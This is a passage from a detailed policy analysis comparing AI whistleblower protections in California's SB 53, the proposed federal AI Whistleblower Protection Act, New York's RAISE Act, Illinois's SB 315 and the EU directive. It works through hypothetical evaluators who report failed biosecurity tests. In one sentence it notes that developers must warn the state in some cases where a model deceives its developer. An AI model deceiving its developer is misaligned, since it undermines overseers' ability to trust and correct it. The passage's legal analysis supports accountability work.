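A covered employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline also accepts these reports.

The statute does not define "federal authority," and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that the term includes members of Congress. The statute does not protect reports to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not list California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, among the recipients for employees' reports of danger. Employees can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5.

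Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must send the person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

An employee may use the internal channel with a good-faith belief in the danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them. The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

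Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing every year. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of people at frontier companies suggests the requirement is needed. One respondent did not know their company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them.

### Three people and one failed test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen. A new model gives that kind of help in a test. The managers read the result but keep the release date and plan no new safeguards. A staff biosecurity evaluator, a server engineer and a contracted tester all know what happened.

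The evaluator is a covered employee on any sensible reading. She can go to the attorney general before the release if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The test result helps her show that the model gives dangerous advice, but she would need other evidence, such as what is known about the pathogen, to support the casualty estimate. If she is less sure, she can use the anonymous channel, which carries the risk that LawAI describes.

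If the server engineer helps protect the model from theft, he can argue that he is responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident and is therefore a covered employee. If a court agrees, he can also report the biological danger, because the law does not limit covered employees to reporting dangers in their own field.

An employee who only keeps the servers running probably has to wait for a violation before he can report the company with less risk. Releasing the model would be a violation, because the company would be breaking its promise about safeguards. Publicly stating that the model had passed the test would also be one. He could then report the company to any government agency, but the public could already be using the model by then. Reporting a planned violation would be riskier, since the company could still change its mind.

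SB 53 does not cover contractors in either tier, so the contracted tester has the least protection, despite possibly knowing the most about the result. A confidentiality agreement can stop the tester from warning the attorney general, and the developer can end the contract. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but that would be harder for a tester employed by an independent evaluation firm.

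The tester could write to the Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public, but that channel is for critical safety incidents, and a failed test is not one. The office may also ignore reports from the public, and the law does not protect the people who send them.

Under the July draft, the engineer could have reported the danger before the release regardless of his duties, and so could the tester, despite the confidentiality agreement.

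### What retaliation costs the company

If the company fires the evaluator, SB 53 splits the burden of proof as the House Ombuds checklist recommends. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must prove that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order a temporary stop to the retaliation, and must consider whether refusing to do so would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

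The law is less clear about what money an employee can recover. Luskin complains that it does not specify back pay or damages, which whistleblower laws typically include. LawAI expects that an employee who sues could recover damages, and SB 53 preserves remedies available under other California laws. Luskin also mentions one possible remedy, the older rule against firing someone for reasons that violate public policy, which might help some employees SB 53 does not cover. The law does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether canceling a whistleblower's shares is retaliation.

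The penalty for retaliation is oddly small compared with the penalties for other violations. A large developer that publishes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalty for retaliation, which comes from section 1102.5, is still at most $10,000 per person.

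Even $1 million is less than 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit is still the better deterrent, but it depends on an employee who is willing to sue.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it was initially unclear which companies it covered. Late that month, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though Anthropic had told legislators that the bill would govern developers like itself. Employees may not know whether the law applies because they may not know how much computing power went into a model.

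The state also needed people who could understand whistleblowers' reports. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. They also cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the number of respondents, so the result may reflect only a small group.

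Ganz and Koch's main complaint is that the law leaves employees, rather than developers, with the burden of warning the state. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but it need not warn the state about a specific danger in a released model until harm has occurred, except in some cases where the model deceives its developer. Ganz and Koch hoped that the Office of Emergency Services would demand more detailed assessments from companies, so that fewer employees would have to risk their jobs. The statute gives the office little power to do so. The office must set up a confidential channel for summaries of risks from internal use, but a developer can choose its own reasonable schedule for sending them, and the statute doesn't let the office dictate what a company tests.

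It is also unclear what the attorney general could do with the evaluator's report. If the company has violated its framework, the attorney general can sue. If the model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene. The attorney general could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives none of them new power to stop the release.

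The public cannot yet tell how many people have used the new protections. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general does not have to publish annual reports with anonymized totals until January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the statute does not require it to review who counts as a covered employee.

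The attorney general's totals will include only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. They will exclude warnings that stayed inside a company or went to a federal agency, and probably any report from the server engineer. A low number could mean that companies fixed problems early, that few employees were covered, or that covered employees were afraid to come forward.

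## 2025 and 2026: the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a federal bill that predates California's SB 53, would protect most of the people SB 53 leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written to OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced it on May 15, 2025. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is a leading cosponsor. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460. Coons's office said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI workers from going to the government.

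### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports about "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". A vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire an AI system about as capable as the most advanced systems of its time. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety.

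The federal bill's security clause would protect an engineer who warned a regulator that a model was badly guarded, even if no one had stolen it yet. SB 53's rule on stolen models, by contrast, requires a report only after someone is hurt.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any current or former employee or independent contractor |
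| Which employers | Frontier developers | Any business that pays people for work |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | "Substantial and specific", with no set number |
| Recipients outside the company | The state attorney general or a federal authority | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and members and committees of Congress |
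| What a worker can win | Legal fees and a court order against retaliation; the law does not mention back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

Inside the company, a worker could report a problem to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or stop it.

The bill has no computing threshold. Its definition of AI covers almost all machine learning but excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A small company that trains models only on protein sequences would therefore have to comply, and an evaluator who expected a model's misuse to cause a dozen deaths could qualify for protection.

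### From a complaint to a jury

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure and burdens of proof from section 42121(b) of title 49, a statute for aviation workers. As under SB 53, once the worker shows that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have acted the same way without it. If a company fired an evaluator three weeks after she wrote to a senator, the timing would help her show that the letter contributed to the firing. The company would then need evidence that it would have fired her anyway, such as a layoff list drawn up before her letter.

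If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court, where either side can ask for a jury. The deadline for suing is six years from the retaliation or three years from the day the worker learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. These long deadlines could mislead workers, because the aviation statute gives them only 90 days to file the original complaint, and a worker who misses that deadline may have no route to court.

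An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and won her case after 18 months out of work would receive $900,000 in double back pay, plus interest, and regain her old job and seniority.

Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not require arbitration first. Under the bill, an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have blocked a report to Congress. The ban on retaliation also covers "post-employment" terms, which would give former employees a good argument against a company that canceled their vested equity because of a report.

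However, the bill does not stop a company from putting an unenforceable restriction in a contract. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They point out that an employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may stay silent anyway. They propose copying a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, Rule 21F-17, which prohibits even unsuccessful attempts to impede a report to the commission.

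### When a token response becomes a defense

The most useful amendment Gitau and colleagues propose would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer responded. Gitau and colleagues call the added phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts would take years to settle what it means.

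Suppose a biosecurity evaluator tells her managers that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. They hold one meeting, add a sentence to the terms of use forbidding weapons work, and keep the release date. She writes to a member of Congress, and the company fires her. When she claims retaliation, the company produces the minutes and the new terms of use to show that it responded, and argues that there was therefore no AI violation for her to report. The parties are then arguing about whether one meeting and one sentence were an appropriate response, rather than about why the company fired her.

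Gitau and colleagues warn that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. The evaluator would need to show only that a sensible person with her knowledge could have found the response inadequate. She could probably show that on these facts. She would have more trouble if the company had added a filter that she considered too weak, since experts can disagree about how well a filter works.

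The clause has a timing problem that the reasonable belief standard does not solve. A company cannot fail to respond to a danger that nobody has told it about, so a literal reading might not protect an employee's first warning to a supervisor. An employee who discovers a danger the night before a release may have no failure to report until the model is public. A court might well reject that reading, but few employees would want to risk their jobs on it.

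The clause sensibly gives a company the chance to fix a problem before the government hears about it, and discourages reports from employees who simply disagree with a careful decision. New York's general whistleblower law handles this better. Employees are expected to tell a supervisor first, unless the danger is imminent and serious. Congress could copy that rule and drop the appropriateness test.

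### People who test another company's model

The bill protects a freelance tester whom the developer pays directly. The case of a researcher at an independent evaluation firm is more complicated, because the firm, not the developer, employs the researcher.

The bill would forbid the evaluation firm to punish this researcher for reporting a violation to a regulator, even if the violation was not the firm's own. But the developer could stop giving the firm access to its models, or refuse to work with that researcher again. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as giving the researcher no claim against the developer, although a lawyer might try to use the bill's ban on "indirectly" blacklisting someone. The bill protects internal reports only when they go to someone at the worker's own employer, so a warning to the developer's head of safety might not be protected.

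The proposed amendment would cover any person or organization that has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also bind any company that can influence that person's work through a contract, even an unpaid one. The amendment would let unpaid partners go straight to federal court, because reinstatement and back pay make little sense for them.

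Grassley has dealt with a similar problem before. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. In 2010 they complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries that year. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the section also protected employees of a public company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues reasonably conclude that Congress should get the definition right at the start.

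But their wording is probably too broad. A business customer trying out a model before its release may also have access under a written agreement, and a popular model could have thousands of these customers. Developers might also give fewer outsiders access if each gained a right to sue. Limiting protection to contractors who assess or manage risk, as SB 1047 did, would cover evaluators but not every early customer.

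### State law, shares and visas

The only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law, while most of the law on frontier AI comes from the states. An employee who reported that a developer had broken the safety framework it published under SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the report also described a federal violation or a danger the developer had not responded to. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and add state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of protected reports.

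They concede that this would cause legal complications. Federal officials and juries would have to judge whether an employee had reasonably interpreted a state statute, perhaps before any state court had interpreted it. The amendment would also partly overlap with section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report violations of state law. Those employees would mainly gain double back pay. Contractors, whom the California section does not cover, would gain much more. The amendment would lose much of its value if Congress preempted state AI laws.

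Equity is a bigger problem in AI than in most industries. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for one year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about a normal year's total pay. The doubling would therefore make up for a year of lost equity, but not for earlier unvested grants, which could be worth several years' salary.

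Courts might award unvested equity under the current bill, but they have often treated its loss as speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. The amendment would explicitly include equity in back pay, though a court would still have to value shares in a private company.

Workers on H-1B or similar visas who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, and winning a case two years later does little for someone who has already had to leave. Under the proposal, withdrawing a worker's visa petition in response to a report would count as retaliation. If the worker could credibly show, with documents, that retaliation had put their immigration status at risk, the Department of Homeland Security would grant work authorization and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

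### Reports made for the wrong reasons

Each of these additions would also encourage weak complaints. Someone who expected to lose their job in an ordinary layoff could report a vague danger and then claim that the layoff was retaliation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode raised the same concern about SB 53.

Another proposed amendment would create a presumption of retaliation if an employer punished a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer would then have to prove otherwise. California adopted a similar presumption in SB 497.

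An example from Tech Policy Press illustrates the case for it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. An outsider cannot tell which account is right. The company is better able than a former employee to document its reasons, so it seems fair to ask it to do so.

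The presumption adds less than it might seem to, because the bill already requires a worker to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and punishment soon after a report is often good evidence of that. The presumption also risks encouraging opportunistic claims, so it is one of the easier amendments to give up.

The bill's strongest check on bad claims is its requirement that a danger be substantial and specific. In 2025 three business groups, including TechNet, told California legislators that nearly identical wording in SB 53 was too open to interpretation. They would have the same reason to object to the federal bill, and more cause for concern because it protects far more people.

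### $10,000 or $50 million

The bill imposes no fine for retaliation, so a company would pay only what the worker won. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Secretary of Labor, after a hearing, fine an organization up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Their proposal would also allow fines of up to $10,000 for individuals who retaliate.

For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the 1 percent ceiling would be $50 million, or 5,000 times the maximum fine under California's section 1102.5, which is fixed at $10,000. Such a company takes in $10,000 in about a minute, the $900,000 in double back pay from the earlier example in about an hour and a half, and $50 million in a little under four days.

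A fixed $10,000 fine cannot deter a company like that. But the bill applies to almost any business that uses AI, and revenue is a poor measure of what some businesses can afford. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales and a 2 percent profit margin could be fined up to $50 million, half its annual profit, for punishing one employee who complained about its scheduling software. The Secretary could choose a lower fine, but a sensible amendment would reserve the 1 percent ceiling for large frontier developers or for retaliation against employees who report the most serious dangers.

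Gitau and colleagues also propose criminal penalties for managers who knowingly and willfully retaliate, with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. They expect the threat of prosecution to matter more than actual prosecutions. It might deter a manager who would not care about a fine on the company, but it could also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever filed a report.

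### Going public with a biological finding

Under the bill, a worker who takes a concern to a newspaper has no protection, however urgent the danger. The proposed amendment would protect public disclosure in three situations:

- The worker has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The worker reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious.
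- The worker reasonably believes that reporting through the usual channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower law for government employees could cover an air marshal who had spoken to a reporter. Gitau and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe protection for disclosures made directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States. Protecting such disclosures at private AI companies would still be a large step.

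They argue that it could spare companies heavier regulation, because the public would hear about a danger quickly even if no regulator had been watching for it. Publicity helps when a chatbot gives children harmful advice, because parents can respond at once. But if a model helps people make a pathogen, would-be attackers also learn from the publicity which model to use.

The amendment's exclusion of classified information would not solve the problem, because a private company's test results are usually not classified, even when they include the model's step-by-step advice on growing a virus. A worker could publish the whole transcript and claim protection by arguing that the danger was imminent.

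A narrower rule could protect a public statement that a model had failed a biosecurity test and that the company planned to release it anyway, but not disclosure of the prompts, the answers or the laboratory methods. The worker could give those details to a regulator. With that limit, the case for public disclosure as a last resort is fairly strong, particularly when a release is days away and officials have not replied.

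Reports to officials also carry some risk. The federal bill lets a worker send confidential test results to any member of Congress, but it lacks SB 53's safeguards on public records and trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act", so a worker who gave classified material to someone without clearance would probably lose protection. Congress should add rules on how recipients store and share unclassified biological findings. This would address companies' legitimate worry without limiting who may report.

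### Broad support and little movement

The bill has backing from both parties. Besides Coons, its original Senate cosponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, joined Obernolte in the House.

In 2025 a coalition of 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the committee responsible for the bill, to support it. Senator Grassley's office quoted them as arguing that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The signatories included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Signals Network and Encode, but no AI developer. Gandhi had defended SB 53's narrower coverage but endorsed the federal bill, which would protect any employee and many contractors, as a "vital safety valve".

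This support has not produced a vote on the bill itself. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions only as introduced in June 2026, 13 months after Grassley introduced the bill. The tracker covers selected AI bills and showed only one that had become law, a ban on publishing sexual images of people without their consent.

On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons tried another route by filing an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendment's protections were nearly identical to those in the original bill, and it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. It faced heavy competition, as the Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 200 amendments filed that day, most of them to the same defense bill. The Record also shows that the amendment was "ordered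 to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but did not have to.

*The Future of AI Regulation*, Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, describes both versions as pending, and they appear to be pending still in December 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

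## 2025 and 2026: New York, Illinois and the European Union

While the federal bill was pending, two more states passed laws on frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and both take most of their definitions from California's SB 53. The three states differ more on whistleblowers. New York relies on its general labor law, while Illinois has both a general law and a section specific to AI. The European Union already had a whistleblower directive covering many industries, and extended it to cover its AI Act in August 2026.

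### The section New York removed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Their first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a whistleblower section much like SB 1047's. It protected reports to the attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the developer had broken no law, and covered the same officers, contractors and unpaid advisers.

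Legislators cut this section, along with a requirement for annual audits, before they passed the bill in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes Bores's explanation that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

That argument would have been much weaker before 2022, because a worker relying on section 740 of the Labor Law generally had to show that the employer had actually broken a law and endangered the public. Now a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is enough, according to the Central New York Business Journal. The same reform extended protection to independent contractors, according to JD Supra, and Hogan Lovells notes that it doubled the time limit for suing to two years.

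Bores was mostly right, and the general law, section 740, is in some ways better than the section he gave up. The draft defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whereas section 740 sets no numerical threshold. Section 740 also applies to employers of every size, including small makers of biological design tools.

New York still lost some protections by relying on Section 740 instead of the draft's whistleblower provisions. Section 740 defines an employee as someone who works for pay, which probably leaves out unpaid advisers. The draft also barred developers from preventing a disclosure, so it could have been used against a confidentiality agreement before anyone had spoken up, whereas Section 740 mainly bans retaliation.

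The RAISE Act's safety duties apply to any frontier model operating in New York, but state labor law generally protects people who work in the state, and several leading AI companies are headquartered in California. An evaluator in San Francisco who found a danger in a model covered by the Act would probably have to rely on California's whistleblower laws.

### What changed in December 2025

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterward. MultiState reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills sent to her, more than any predecessor. In December 2025 she sent back the RAISE Act with heavy edits. Her draft replaced the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to a City & State New York report cited by the San Francisco Public Press.

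AI companies had been asking for New York's bill to match California's law more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). That week Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Bores told Fox News that "AI oligarchs" were trying to buy statehouses. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, an industry group, defended the changes, saying that matching laws would help create a national standard in practice.

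Hochul signed the original bill on December 19. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026.

The Public Press credits the sponsors of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with preserving the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability, and the final text does keep some of them. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer faces penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the program, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has broad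 power to write rules.

The bill that passed in June would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the most important provision for biological weapons, but the final law omits it. Large developers must instead publish and follow frameworks that they write themselves, as in California.

The definition of the biological danger changed too. In the March 2025 draft, harm by a human attacker counted only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Trials comparing people with and without AI would have been direct evidence of such uplift. The final law uses SB 53's test of "expert-level assistance", along with its casualty threshold and its exclusion for public information.

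The rule on stolen models also became weaker. The March draft required a report when the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now a report is required only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. In New York, at least, these narrow definitions do not limit what employees may report, because employees' protection comes from section 740.

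### Illinois protects employees twice

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The bill had bipartisan support and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

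Illinois's law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, including the clause on biological weapons. Its whistleblower section, Section 20, also copies California's narrow group of covered employees. These employees may report the same dangers as in California, or a violation of the act, to similar recipients and to Illinois's emergency management agency. An earlier Illinois bill would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk.

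Near its end, the Illinois act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already protected any employee who reported a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a government agency or a supervisor. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, and there is no casualty threshold. The general law therefore protects more people than Section 20, covers more dangers and requires less certainty, so Illinois did not repeat California's main mistake.

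A sentence that legislators added to the general act protects employees who in good faith disclose a violation of the new AI law. Unlike the older protections for reporting violations and dangers, it does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that a developer had broken its safety framework. A court might decide that legislators did not intend this, so an employee would be unwise to rely on it.

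Section 20 is still useful to safety staff. As in California, it gives them an anonymous internal channel at large developers and forbids contracts that would stop them from making a protected report. Its remedies are weak, though, because the act's list of fines does not include retaliation and the act creates no private right to sue. A fired evaluator would have to bring a claim under the general act.

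The act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 does not cover employee reports. The legislators presumably meant Section 20. They should correct the reference, because a report on a failed biological test could contain details that help an attacker.

The whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but large developers do not have to write and follow a framework until January 2028. Until then, an employee could report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or an incident that the company kept from the state, but not a failure to write or follow a framework.

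### What an auditor can find

Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Dunne notes that no other US jurisdiction requires this. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the audit's result.

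The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

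Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological test before each release, and the developer releases six models in a year. An auditor could compare the release dates with the test records and discover that two models were released without the test. An evaluator who worked on one of them might know nothing about the other. The auditor also has less to lose than an employee, although an audit firm that wants to be hired again may hesitate to criticize its client.

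An employee can know things that are never written down. An evaluator, for example, might have heard a manager decide to ignore a bad result, or might know that a test used easy questions. More importantly, an evaluator can warn the state the day before a release, while an annual audit might not review that release until ten months later.

The audit also measures only compliance. If a company sets a weak threshold for biological risk and sticks to it, the auditor can honestly give it a good report, although an employee could still report the danger.

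The act also does not protect an auditor who becomes a whistleblower. Section 20 covers only the developer's employees, and the developer can impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. The attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas New York's March 2025 draft would have given its attorney general the full report on request.

The argument for this approach is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a similar logic behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. Illinois has added a serious check, but much of the work goes to a private firm that the developer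 chooses.

### Europe's directive reaches the AI Act

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 to protect people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health and data protection. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the directive to breaches of its own rules. That provision took effect on August 2, 2026.

The directive protects far more people than any of the three state laws. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. Organizations connected to the whistleblower are covered too, so a developer could be breaking the law if it canceled its contract with an evaluation firm because one of the firm's testers had gone to a regulator.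 The proposed amendments to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act are meant to close the same gap in coverage.

The directive covers a narrower range of reports in one respect, because they must concern a breach of the AI Act and not only a danger. This may matter little for biological weapons. The act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Releasing a model that helps novices make a pathogen, without adequate safeguards, would probably be a breach. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so an evaluator need not wait for the release before reporting.

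Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They may report inside the company or go directly to a national authority or an EU body. If they then suffer harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had another reason.

Unlike the American laws on frontier AI, the directive expressly allows people to go public in some circumstances. Whistleblowers may do so after reporting to an authority if nobody takes appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably not deal with it, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation. A biosecurity evaluator could probably meet the test for imminent danger shortly before a model's release.

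The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, in any official EU language. During the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet fully protect people who used it to send reports about the AI Act.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks, one of which is CBRN weapons. For that risk, they assess whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its possible impact, and the code sets no minimum number of casualties. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model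 only if its risk stays within that level. This is closer to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases than anything in the three state laws, although the company still sets the level.

The code is less demanding about whistleblowers. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks. The directive is much more useful to a worker because a court can enforce it.

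The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The package did not delay the whistleblower protections, but employees cannot report a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties apply. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for biological weapons, have applied since August 2025.

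The main weakness of the European protections is their limited reach outside Europe. Each member state enforces the directive through its own courts, and most of the leading developers are American. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if a California company fired them for it, they might struggle to find a European court that could order the company to reinstate them.

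The EU also depends partly on companies to report their own incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office and contrasts it with doubts about whether US state laws could handle similar events. It adds that the European reporting duty also has important limits.

### Four sets of rules compared

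The table treats each state's general whistleblower law and its AI law together, since an employee could use either.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee for violations of law; only covered employees for other dangers | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Any employee, with extra rights for covered employees | Workers, contractors, applicants, former workers, shareholders, relatives and others |
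| What they may report | Violations of law, or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Government agencies or managers for violations; the attorney general, a federal authority or managers for other dangers | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body | A government agency or a supervisor | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in some cases |
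| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000, plus lost pay and possible punitive damages | No fine in the AI law; the employee can sue under the general act | Set by each member state |
| Maximum fine for breaking AI safety duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
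| Biological weapons clause | Expert-level help that risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | Significantly lower barriers to an attack, or greater impact (Code of Practice) |

### General labor law or a special law for AI

New York's decision to drop its special whistleblower section raised the question of whether a special section or a general whistleblower law protects AI workers better. California business groups had made an argument like Bores's against SB 53, but it was weaker there because California's section 1102.5 is much narrower than New York's section 740.

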